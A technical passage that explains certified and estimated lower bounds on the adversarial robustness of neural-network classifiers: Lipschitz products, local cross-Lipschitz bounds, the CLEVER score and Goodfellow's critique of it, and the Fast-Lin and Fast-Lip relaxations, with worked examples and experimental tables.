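In the small example network, the gradient of the margin is (1, 1) where only the first unit is on, (0, 2) where both are on, (−1, 1) where only the second is on, and zero where both are off. The largest ℓ2 norm is 2, and so is the largest ℓ1 norm. The margin at (0.5, 0.7) is 1, so the guarantee gives a radius of 0.5 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. This is the exact distance in ℓ∞, but the exact ℓ2 distance is 0.6. The ℓ2 bound is smaller because it is calculated as if the margin fell at the maximum rate of 2 all the way. On the shortest route, straight down to (0.5, 0.1), the margin falls at rate 1 over the first 0.2 and at rate 2 only over the remaining 0.4.

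### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A large network has too many gradients to list, so in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer separately. If layer k stretches the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $L_k$, the whole network stretches it by at most the product of these factors. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so $L_k$ is at most the *operator norm* of the layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. In ℓ2, the operator norm is the matrix's largest singular value.

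Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for the eight layers of AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier from 2012. Ignoring the network's normalization layers, the product of these bounds is about 793,000, so a margin of 10 would certify an ℓ2 radius of roughly 0.00001. They cautioned that a large product does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

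On the example network, the first layer has the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output weights are (1, −1). In ℓ2 both layers have norm √2, so the product is 2 and the radius is 0.5, the same as the full list of gradients gave. In ℓ∞ both layers have norm 2, so the product is 4 and the radius is only 0.25, half the true distance. The ℓ∞ bound is loose because the product allows for both hidden units' inputs changing by 2 at once, which cannot happen when x₁ and x₂ each change by at most 1. Raising both x₁ and x₂ by 1 raises the first unit's input by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged, while raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 raises only the second's by 2.

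Each additional layer can add another such mismatch. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared the radii certified using the product with the perturbations found by attacks on 100 images per network, each with a random target class. For a two-layer MNIST network, the certified ℓ2 radius averaged 0.40, while the attack's perturbations averaged 1.88. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the attack's average was 0.97 and the certified average was 0.0003, which is a sound bound but too small to be of practical use.

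### Local rates of change

A global Lipschitz constant also has a more basic defect, which Hein and Andriushchenko identified in 2017. An ideal robust classifier would have nearly constant scores over large regions and change sharply between them, so its global constant would reflect those sharp transitions even when they are far from the input x. Only the gradients near x affect how much the scores change under a perturbation that stays near x.

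They therefore took the maximum over a ball of radius R around x. The resulting guarantee holds only inside that ball, so R also caps the radius:

$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{g_j(x)}{\max_{y\in B_p(x,R)}\|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q},\ R\right\}.$$

Increasing R raises the cap, but the larger ball may contain points with steeper gradients. A binary search finds the best R, where these two effects balance.

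At (0.5, 0.7), using a local Lipschitz constant does not improve the example network's ℓ2 bound, because the steeper region begins only 0.141 away. At (−1, 1.5), the margin is 0.3 and the steeper region is 1.77 away, so the local constant of √2 certifies a radius of 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212, compared with 0.15 from the global constant of 2. The local bound equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

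Hein and Andriushchenko also used the gradient of the margin, the difference between the two scores, rather than bounding each score separately. If both scores rise steeply in the same direction, each has a large Lipschitz constant, but the margin barely changes. They called the margin's Lipschitz constant the *cross-Lipschitz constant*.

The remaining problem is to bound the largest gradient in a ball without searching it. They solved it for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU, whose slope σ′ rises steadily from 0 to 1. If hidden unit r has input weights $u_r$ and contributes to the score of class j with weight $w_{jr}$, then

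$$\|\nabla g(y)\|_2^2=\sum_{r,m}\beta_{rm}\,\sigma'(u_r\cdot y)\,\sigma'(u_m\cdot y),\qquad \beta_{rm}=(w_{cr}-w_{jr})(w_{cm}-w_{jm})\,u_r\cdot u_m.$$

The sum runs over pairs of hidden units, and the β values are fixed. For any y in the ℓ2 ball of radius R around x, the input $u_r\cdot y$ to hidden unit r stays within $R\|u_r\|_2$ of its value at x. Since σ′ is nondecreasing, each product of slopes is largest when both inputs are at their maximum and smallest when both are at their minimum. Using the largest product where β is positive and the smallest where β is negative gives an upper bound on the sum. The bound is usually not exact, because no single y attains all of these extremes at once.

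In tests on networks with 1,024 hidden units, the local guarantee was stronger than the global one for every dataset and training method. On average, the global radius was 0.69 times the local one for an MNIST network trained without regularization, and 0.13 times for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

The method is limited to one hidden layer because deeper networks require too much computation. In a deeper network, the gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and Hein and Andriushchenko note that the bound has to treat almost every path separately. One hidden layer of 1,024 units gives about a million pairs of paths, while two such layers give about a million paths and a trillion pairs. For a 32-layer residual network, they could report only the sizes of successful attacks, and they called tight lower bounds for deep networks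 a major open problem.

### CLEVER: estimating the constant from samples

CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses the local guarantee above but estimates the largest gradient norm, so it can be applied to large networks but does not give a proven bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing this norm exactly is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

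For one image, one norm and one rival class, Weng and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R = 5 around the image. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin by backpropagation, the routine that supplies gradients during training, and take its dual norm.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the rest.
3. Do this for 500 batches, which yields 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
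4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its right endpoint, â. The score is the smaller of g(x)/â and R.

For an attacker who accepts any wrong class, they repeat the procedure for every rival and take the lowest score.

The fourth step is what distinguishes CLEVER from simply taking the largest gradient found. It relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the maximum of many independent draws from the same distribution. If the suitably rescaled maximum settles into a stable, non-trivial distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit:

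$$G(y)=\exp\left\{-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{k}\right\}\ \text{for } y<a,\qquad G(y)=1\ \text{for } y\ge a.$$

Here a is the endpoint, b the scale and k the shape. The gradient norms of a Lipschitz function cannot exceed its Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues chose this family and treated a as that constant. Sampling rarely finds the maximum norm, but the fitted endpoint can lie above every sampled norm, which partly corrects for this.

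A ReLU network does not strictly meet the theorem's condition. Its gradient is constant within each linear region, so the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, which Weng and colleagues prove for one hidden layer. With enough draws, the maximum equals the largest of these values, so its distribution does not converge to a reverse Weibull distribution. The fit can still be a good approximation when the network has a very large number of small regions, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

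For each image, Weng and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the 500 maxima with the fitted curve. Across 11 networks, three kinds of target class and two norms, the test failed to reject the fit at the 5% level for between 93.3% and 100% of images. This support is weaker than it looks because they had fitted the curve to the same 500 maxima, which makes rejection less likely. The test also checks the shape of the distribution where there are data, while CLEVER relies on the endpoint, where there are few or none.

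An earlier method, published by Wood and Zhang in 1996, estimated Lipschitz constants by applying extreme value theory to the slopes between pairs of random points. Weng and colleagues found that it failed badly on neural networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, it gave an average ℓ2 score of 2.50, although an attack had succeeded at an average distance of 0.37. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is far below the steepest one. Sampling gradients avoids this problem.

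### What CLEVER found on ImageNet

At the time, most lower bounds could be computed only for small networks. Weng and colleagues ran CLEVER on three standard ImageNet classifiers and compared its scores with the sizes of the perturbations the Carlini–Wagner attack found for the same images. The table gives the ℓ2 averages for 100 images with random target classes.

| Network | Attack | CLEVER | Images where CLEVER exceeds the attack |
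|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

The averages look plausible as lower bounds, and Weng and colleagues thought the small gaps suggested that the attack was close to optimal. The running time was manageable. On one graphics card, a batch took from 2.9 seconds for MobileNet to 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so all 500 batches would take 24 to 74 minutes per image and target. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

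In ℓ∞ the scores were much lower than the size of the attacks' perturbations, at about 0.002 against 0.012 for all three networks. One reason may be the sampling radius of 5. Pixel values span a range of 1, so an ℓ∞ ball of that radius contains every possible image, and the "local" constant is effectively global.

Defensive distillation did not make CLEVER, which uses logits rather than probabilities, overestimate robustness. The defence raised the average untargeted ℓ2 CLEVER score only from 0.72 to 0.87 on MNIST and from 0.07 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

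The best check on the size of CLEVER scores comes from two toy MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, small enough for the exact verifier Reluplex. In the paper that introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, Weng and colleagues report exact average ℓ∞ distances of 0.078 and 0.068 for these networks. The average CLEVER scores were 0.043 and 0.039, a little over half the true values. The score can therefore be informative on average, but these averages don't show whether the score for a given image is a safe lower bound.

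### Why an estimate is not a certificate

The last column of the table shows that the CLEVER score is not always a lower bound. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the size of a successful perturbation for 23% of images with random targets, 25% when the target was the least likely class, and 15% when it was the runner-up. Weng and colleagues point out that most of the excesses were fairly small. However, these percentages count only the errors that one attack exposed. The score may also exceed the true minimum on other images for which no one has found a small enough perturbation to show it.

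In ℓ2, the average targeted score exceeded the average size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations in five of 33 combinations of network and target, when it should have been smaller. Three of the five involved an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, which are flat below zero and above a fixed input. With the least likely class as the target, this network's average score was 3.31 and the average perturbation was 2.35. The network also had the lowest acceptance rates in the goodness-of-fit test, and its score changed the most with the number of samples. Units that are flat on both sides produce more regions with small gradients, so random samples probably missed the steep parts.

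Every sampled gradient norm is at most the true maximum, so missing the steepest region makes L too small and the radius too large, which overstates the classifier's robustness. Fitting a curve to the samples can compensate only if they contain some information about the region they missed.

In the example network, suppose no sample lands where x₁ exceeds x₂. Every sampled gradient is then (1, 1) or zero, so the estimated constant in ℓ2 is √2 and the score is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, above the true distance of 0.6. With only two inputs this is very unlikely, because the region takes up a large share of any ball big enough to matter. But suppose the network also has inputs that don't affect its output, for a total of 150,528, the number that Weng and colleagues give for an ImageNet image. The true distance is still 0.6, but a point drawn from the ball of radius 5 now typically moves only 5/√150,528 ≈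 0.013 along any one direction. Reaching the region where x₁ exceeds x₂ takes a movement of 0.141 in one particular direction, about eleven times the typical amount, and the chance that any of the 512,000 samples gets there is less than one in 10²⁰. Every batch maximum is then √2, so CLEVER has no spread to extrapolate from and returns 0.707.

Real networks have far more bends than this one, in many directions, so random samples capture more of the variation. That is probably why CLEVER usually works much better than in this example. But Szegedy and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image does not find efficiently. Because CLEVER samples at random, it can miss pockets that an attack reaches by following the gradient.

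### Goodfellow's staircase

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) made the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and supported it with a construction that makes CLEVER fail arbitrarily badly.

Start with an ordinary undefended network g, which has adversarial examples very close to its inputs. Put a staircase function in front of it that rounds every input value up to the nearest of c levels,

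$$h(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ceil}(cx)}{c},$$

and call the combined classifier f(x) = g(h(x)). With c = 255 the rounding reduces images to 8-bit precision, which barely affects what the classifier does. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point lands exactly on a jump with probability zero. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is therefore zero. The estimated Lipschitz constant is zero too, and CLEVER treats f as a constant function that no attack could fool. The adversarial examples of g are still there.

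A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow anticipated this objection. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the combined classifier Lipschitz continuous, with a very large constant, so the theory applies. As the ramps get narrower, the probability that any of a fixed number of samples lands on one goes to zero.

This is correct, but the ramps have to be far narrower than the paper's illustration suggests. Goodfellow draws them a fifth as wide as a step, and says that the derivative at a random point is zero with high probability as the width shrinks. That probability is for one input value, but an image has thousands, and the gradient is zero only if all of them are on flat parts. At the width drawn, about 600 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would be on a ramp, each with five times its normal slope. CLEVER would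 then find larger gradients than without the staircase, and give a lower score. For the gradient to be zero at all 512,000 samples, the ramps would have to cover much less than one part in 1.6 billion of each step. Such a ramp exists mathematically, so the counterexample is valid, but in 32-bit arithmetic the ramp is too narrow to represent and behaves like a jump.

Goodfellow's other argument, which concerns this kind of arithmetic, is that CLEVER never meets the conditions of its own theory in practice. CLEVER evaluates programs, not abstract functions of real numbers. On a digital computer, rounding makes any function that changes at all change in discrete jumps, and a function with jumps is not Lipschitz continuous, as the theory requires it to be.

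Taken literally, the argument is too broad. It applies equally to every proof that treats a network as a function of real numbers, including proofs that everyone would count as certificates, and for those the remedy is to bound the rounding error. Goodfellow's practical concern is more serious. If sigmoid units (units whose output levels off at both ends) saturate, the gradient through them can round to zero, and CLEVER would then report high robustness without warning. A user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have disappeared. The same gradient masking misled attack-based evaluations, and Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER shares their flaw.

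### The reply, and what it answers

Later in 2018, the group behind CLEVER replied to Goodfellow. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents a new version of the score and a way of handling staircases, and concludes that the results remedy his concerns.

The new version, *second-order CLEVER*, is for networks with smooth units such as tanh. It starts with the slope at the input itself, which is known exactly, and asks how fast that slope can change. Let b be the dual norm of the gradient at x, and let a be the largest norm in the ball of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Then

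$$g(x+\delta)\ \ge\ g(x)-b\,\|\delta\|_p-\tfrac12\,a\,\|\delta\|_p^2,$$

and solving for the point where the right-hand side reaches zero gives the radius

$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\,g(x)}}{a},$$

again capped at R. With a true upper bound for a, this would be a certificate. Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling and extreme value theory, as before.

On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, the two versions gave similar average scores. For the runner-up class, the first-order score was 0.024 and the second-order score was 0.026, with the second-order score higher on 82% of images. For random targets, the first-order score was higher, at 0.049 compared with 0.036. The attack's average distances were 0.101 for the runner-up class and 0.264 for random targets. These results don't address Goodfellow's objection, because both versions rely on the samples. The second-order version would be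 even less suitable for a ReLU network, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Even if half the samples landed in the steeper region of the example network, sampling would give a = 0, and the formula would reduce to g(x)/b, which is the false value of 0.707.

CLEVER can handle the staircase by using *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), a technique that had recently helped to break defences based on gradient masking. When a step h roughly reproduces its input, BPDA applies h as usual when computing the network's output but treats it as the identity function when computing gradients. The staircase's zero slope therefore doesn't enter the calculation, and CLEVER uses roughly the gradients of the original network.

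Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet with two such masking steps, reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3 and compressing the image as a JPEG. For random targets, the average ℓ2 score was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with reduced colours and 0.278 with compression. Neither step inflated the score, which is what they wanted to show.

They also argue that CLEVER is a tool for a network's own designers, who know about any staircase and can deal with it. CLEVER uses automatic differentiation, not small numerical differences between outputs, so they say limited precision does not cause the same trouble as it does for an attacker without access to the network. They write that the estimate is reasonable unless backpropagation fails.

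The reply works against the staircase construction if the evaluator knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already conceded this case, noting that a user who is aware of the problem could simply remove the staircase. The concern was about users who are unaware of it. The condition "unless backpropagation fails" excludes the disputed case, and the reply offers no way to detect that case. Using scores instead of probabilities avoids saturation in the network's final step, such as the saturation caused by defensive distillation, but not saturation in earlier layers.

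BPDA also changes which classifier the score describes. With colours reduced to 3 bits, a pixel at level 31 of 255 becomes 0, while a pixel at level 32 stays at 32. A one-level change in the pixel can therefore change the network's input by 32 levels, but BPDA treats this as a change of one. The actual classifier may thus have an adversarial example much closer than the score for its smoothed version suggests. The lower scores in the DenseNet experiment do not rule this out, because Weng and colleagues did not measure the true distance for the transformed classifiers.

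Finally, the reply does not address the simplest objection. CLEVER scores for Inception-v3 exceeded the size of known adversarial perturbations on up to a quarter of the images, even though that network had no staircase or deliberate masking.

### CLEVER in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CLEVER occasionally, mainly for comparison with newer scores, and some use a much reduced version. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) compares its own measure with CLEVER on four image classifiers. It uses the largest gradient norm among 100 points sampled within a radius of 0.1 of each image, and does not mention fitting a distribution. The original procedure sampled about 5,000 times as many points, so the reduced version is more likely to miss steep regions.

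*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the name CLEVER for a different quantity, which it lists among its "certified robustness metrics" for classifiers that detect malicious network traffic. This quantity is the average ℓ2 distance between pairs of 100 samples from the same class. The formula does not involve the classifier, its gradient or its margin, so a robust network and a fragile one would get identical scores on the same data. The reported scores, below 1.5 for some kinds of traffic and above 8 for others, measure how spread out the data are.

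A milder and more common error is to call CLEVER a certified method. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a different robustness score, discusses CLEVER under methods that provide provable lower bounds. Surveys of the theory tend to be more accurate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) both present CLEVER as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant.

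Attacks have remained the standard way to measure robustness in practice. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark, measures adversarial robustness with projected gradient descent, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also relies on AutoAttack. Gradient masking also persists. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by a single independent researcher, cites recent work that found it in TRADES, a widely used robust training method, under certain training settings. The review also cites evidence that incorrect gradients had exaggerated the robustness of defences that clean images with a generative model.

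The idea behind CLEVER has lasted better than the score. The local guarantee becomes a certificate once a proved upper bound replaces the sampled maximum, and Fast-Lip did this for multilayer ReLU networks within months of CLEVER's publication. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants and compares them with attack results at radii from 1/2 down to 1/256, for one network trained normally and one trained to have small derivatives. Its bounds followed the failure rates observed under attack, and the radii derived from them are valid because the bounds can only overestimate the constants.

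## Lower bounds from linear relaxation: Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip

Linear relaxation keeps more of a network's structure than a Lipschitz bound, which reduces the network to one number, its steepest slope. Fast-Lin, a linear relaxation method, computes the range of values each neuron can take while the input stays in the ball. It then uses these ranges to bound the margin from below by a linear function of the input. The minimum of a linear function over an ℓp ball has a closed form, so no search is needed. Fast-Lip uses the same neuron ranges to bound the gradient in the local Lipschitz guarantee. Both refine a cruder method called interval propagation.

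### Interval propagation

Suppose each value entering a neuron lies between known limits $l_i$ and $u_i$. The neuron's weighted sum is then at least

$$b+\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,l_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,u_i,$$

and exchanging l and u gives the upper limit. ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating these two steps through the network gives a range for the margin, and if its lower end is positive, the answer is constant on the ball. In the first layer, Hölder's inequality gives the exact range for any norm, which is $w\cdot x+b$ plus or minus $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$.

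In the small example network at (0.5, 0.7), an ℓ∞ radius of ε lets the first unit's input range over 1.2 ± 2ε and the second's over −0.2 ± 2ε. For ε between 0.1 and 0.6, the first unit is always on and the second can be on or off. The second unit's output is at most 2ε − 0.2, so the margin is at least

$$(1.2-2\varepsilon)-(2\varepsilon-0.2)-0.2 = 1.2-4\varepsilon.$$

This bound is positive up to a radius of 0.30, while the exact distance is 0.5. It combines the first unit's lowest output with the second unit's highest, which cannot occur together because the first requires lowering x₁ and the second requires raising it. Keeping only a range for each neuron discards the information about which neurons move together.

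The looseness of the intervals multiplies with more layers. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) computed such layer-by-layer intervals for a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. The first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85, but its computed interval was −11.68 to 13.47, more than 600 times as wide. Intervals are therefore of little use beyond the first layer or two of an ordinarily trained network.

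### Fast-Lin: two parallel lines for each unstable neuron

Fast-Lin avoids most of this loss by keeping each neuron's dependence on the input. Given a range [l, u] for a neuron's input, there are three cases. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is active and passes its input on unchanged. If u ≤ 0 it is inactive and outputs zero. Both are linear, so neither needs an approximation. Only an *unstable* neuron, with l < 0 < u, has a bend inside its range. For these, Weng and colleagues place the ReLU between two parallel lines:

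$$d\,y\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(y)\ \le\ d\,(y-l),\qquad d=\frac{u}{u-l}.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin.

The next step carries these lines back from the margin to the input. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Let $a_r$ be the weight on neuron r. A lower bound on the margin needs the lower line wherever $a_r$ is positive and the upper line wherever it is negative. Either way, the neuron's output becomes $d_r$ times its input plus a constant, with $d_r=1$ for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones. That input is itself a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, so we can substitute again, and continue until only the network's input x is left. The coefficients of x are then

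$$A=\bar w\,D^{(m-1)}W^{(m-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

where $\bar w$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights, $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights of layer k, and $D^{(k)}$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes $d_r$. This is the formula for the network's gradient, except that unstable neurons have a slope between 0 and 1 instead of one or the other.

By the dual norm, a linear function with coefficients A can fall by at most $\varepsilon\|A\|_q$ over the ball, so

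$$g(x+\delta)\ \ge\ A\,x+\beta-\sum_{r\ \text{unstable},\ a_r<0}|a_r|\,d_r\,|l_r|\;-\;\varepsilon\|A\|_q.$$

Here β combines the biases, each propagated through the same slopes, and $a_r$ is now the coefficient of neuron r at its own layer. The sum is the amount the bound loses by using upper lines, which lie above zero at y = 0.

The procedure first needs the ranges [l, u], which are exact in the first layer. For each later layer, Fast-Lin treats every neuron as the network's output and carries the lines back to the input, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. The lines are parallel so that both limits can use the same matrix A with different constants, and one set of matrix products serves both.

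Since the ranges change with ε, there is no formula for the largest radius that the bound certifies. Weng and colleagues find it by binary search, with at most 15 steps, increasing ε when the bound is positive and decreasing it otherwise. A positive bound at any ε proves robustness within that ball, so the search does not affect validity. The certified radius is again the smallest over all rival classes.

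For the example network, the second unit has l = −0.2 − 2ε and u = −0.2 + 2ε, so d = (2ε − 0.2)/4ε. It enters the margin with weight −1 and takes the upper line:

$$g\ \ge\ (x_1+x_2)-d\,(x_1-x_2-l)-0.2.$$

The coefficients are 1 − d for x₁ and 1 + d for x₂, and their absolute values add up to 2, whatever d is. At the centre of the ball, the right-hand side equals 1 − 2εd, which is 1.1 − ε. Moving the input within the ball can lower this by up to 2ε, so the bound is 1.1 − 3ε and the certified radius is 0.367.

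### Fast-Lip: a limit on each component of the gradient

The gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which neurons are on. With one hidden layer, the k-th component of the margin's gradient is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k}=\sum_i \bar w_i\,s_i\,W_{ik},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. Fast-Lin's ranges fix $s_i$ for every active and inactive neuron. For the unstable ones, Fast-Lip takes the worst case. The component is largest when every unstable neuron with a positive product $\bar w_iW_{ik}$ is on and the others are off, and it is smallest in the opposite case. The larger of the two absolute values is a limit $v_k$ on that component throughout the ball.

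In deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats the calculation layer by layer, in effect applying interval propagation to the gradient. Suppose the derivative of a neuron's input with respect to $x_k$ lies between p and q. The derivative of its output has the same range if the neuron is active, is zero if it is inactive, and lies between min(0, p) and max(0, q) if it is unstable. Fast-Lip then combines these ranges using the next layer's weights.

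The last step takes the dual norm of the vector of bounds $v$. Since $\|\nabla g\|_q\le\|v\|_q$ everywhere in the ball of radius ε, the certified radius is the smaller of $g(x)/\|v\|_q$ and ε. CLEVER uses the same formula but replaces the proved bound $\|v\|_q$ with a sampled estimate.

In the example, the gradient is (1, 1) when the second unit is off and (0, 2) when it is on. The bounds on the two components are therefore 1 and 2, which gives an ℓ1 norm of 3 and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/3. No input has the gradient (1, 2), and both actual gradients have an ℓ1 norm of 2, so the result is loose only because the method takes each component's worst case separately.

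| Method | Lower bound on the margin in ℓ∞ | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Intervals | 1.2 − 4ε | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Fast-Lip | 1 − 3ε | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Fast-Lin | 1.1 − 3ε | 0.367 | 0.498 |
| Exact | 1 − 2ε | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Fast-Lin's bound is loose for a different reason. Its linear function is lowest where x₁ and x₂ both fall by ε. There the second unit's input is still −0.2, so the unit is off, but the upper line has the value ε − 0.1, which is the difference between 1 − 2ε and 1.1 − 3ε. In the ℓ2 column, the product of layer norms narrowly beats Fast-Lin, so the more elaborate method is not always better.

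### The 2018 experiments

Weng and colleagues tested both algorithms on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every figure below is an average over 100 test images, excluding any the network misclassified, with a random target class for each. They ran all methods on a single processor core.

They first tested the two toy networks that Reluplex could verify exactly, which had 20 neurons per hidden layer. For each image, they also solved a *linear program* that finds the lowest margin allowed by the same kind of relaxation, so it doesn't need a fixed lower line for each neuron. The fuller version also uses linear programs to find every neuron's range. The ℓ∞ results were as follows.

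| Network (MNIST) | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Linear program, fuller form | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| Three layers | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

In ℓ∞, Fast-Lin certified two fifths of the true distance on the first network and one third on the second. The linear program did only 3% and 7% better. Most of the missing distance was therefore not due to Fast-Lin's choice of parallel lines, and a better solver for the same relaxation could not have recovered it. The choice of method mattered more in ℓ2. On the two-layer network, Fast-Lin certified 0.628, the fuller linear program certified 0.918, and the attack succeeded at 1.196.

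For the three-layer network, Reluplex took 11.6 hours per image on average, the fuller linear program took 7 seconds, and Fast-Lin took 6 milliseconds.

The larger networks had 1,024 or 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, too many for Reluplex. The next table compares certified ℓ∞ radii with the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | Layer norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack | Attack ÷ Fast-Lin | Fast-Lin's time |
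|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0026 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4.2 | 0.16 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 6.7 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 15.8 | 2.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.024 | 13.8 | 26 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | below 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | 0.022 | 16.3 | 11 s |

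On the MNIST networks, the perturbations found by the attack hardly change with depth, while the certified radius falls by almost three quarters. The ratio in the sixth column includes the attack's error, but on the small networks the attack came within 4% and 19% of the exact distance, so most of the ratio's growth with depth probably comes from the bound loosening. Each layer's ranges depend on those of the layers before it, and wider ranges make more neurons unstable, which widens the ranges in later layers.

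The CIFAR-10 radii also have little practical meaning, since a radius of 0.0013 is about a third of one pixel-value step in an 8-bit image. The two-layer MNIST radius of 0.0308 is nearly eight steps.

On the two- and three-layer networks, solving the linear program gave an ℓ∞ radius about 10% larger than Fast-Lin's. Fast-Lin was 133 times faster on the two-layer network and 47 times faster on the three-layer one. In ℓ2, where the ball adds a quadratic constraint, it was about 1,500 and 800 times faster, respectively. Weng and colleagues considered the program computationally infeasible for the deeper networks.

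Fast-Lip quickly became less competitive as networks got deeper. Weng and colleagues explain that many neurons in the last layers are unstable, so taking the worst case for each becomes too pessimistic. The exception was ℓ1 on two-layer networks, where Fast-Lip certified 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for the linear program. The likely reason is the dual norm, which for ℓ1 perturbations counts only the largest gradient component. The bound therefore doesn't loosen when the components reach their limits in different states of the network. In the example, the largest entry is 2 in both the limits (1, 2) and the real gradient (0, 2).

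Weng and colleagues conclude that Fast-Lip outperforms the product of layer norms, but their ℓ2 results include exceptions. On the four-layer MNIST network, the product gave a lower bound of 0.177, compared with 0.065 from Fast-Lip and 0.189 from Fast-Lin. With the least likely class as the target, the product's bound was larger than Fast-Lin's, at 0.237 versus 0.207. Since all three are valid lower bounds, a user can compute each and keep the largest.

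They also used Fast-Lin to evaluate two defences on three-layer MNIST networks. Defensive distillation raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.022 to 0.038, and adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, raised it to 0.173. A higher lower bound does not prove that the true distance increased, because the defended network may just be easier to verify. But successful attacks on an undefended network of the same shape had an average size of 0.148. Since 0.173 is larger, the adversarially trained network was more robust on average, and no future attack can change that. The distilled network's 0.038 is below 0.148, so it does not show that distillation improved robustness.

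### The same bounds from a dual linear program

Wong and Kolter had arrived at the same neuron ranges from another direction some months earlier. They replaced each unstable ReLU by a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains its graph over the range [l, u]. If y is the neuron's input and h its output, the triangle is the set of points with

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge y,\qquad h\le \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l}.$$

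Minimizing the margin subject to these inequalities is a linear program with variables for every neuron. Solving one for each image and rival class would take too long, so the method uses the *dual problem*, a companion maximization. Every permitted choice of the dual variables gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, so neither problem has to be solved.

Wong and Kolter's main theorem shows that the dual of the triangle relaxation has the form of a backward pass through the network. At an unstable neuron, a coefficient that needs an upper bound must be multiplied by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's single upper edge. A coefficient that needs a lower bound can be multiplied by any α between 0 and 1, because every line through the origin with a slope in that range stays below the ReLU. Fast-Lin uses the slope u/(u − l) for both bounds.

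Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) for every neuron, which makes the backward pass linear. The lower line is then parallel to the upper one, and every term matches Fast-Lin's. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the lines for speed. Wong and Kolter, unlike Weng and colleagues, searched for the radius with Newton's method, which needed five or six steps.

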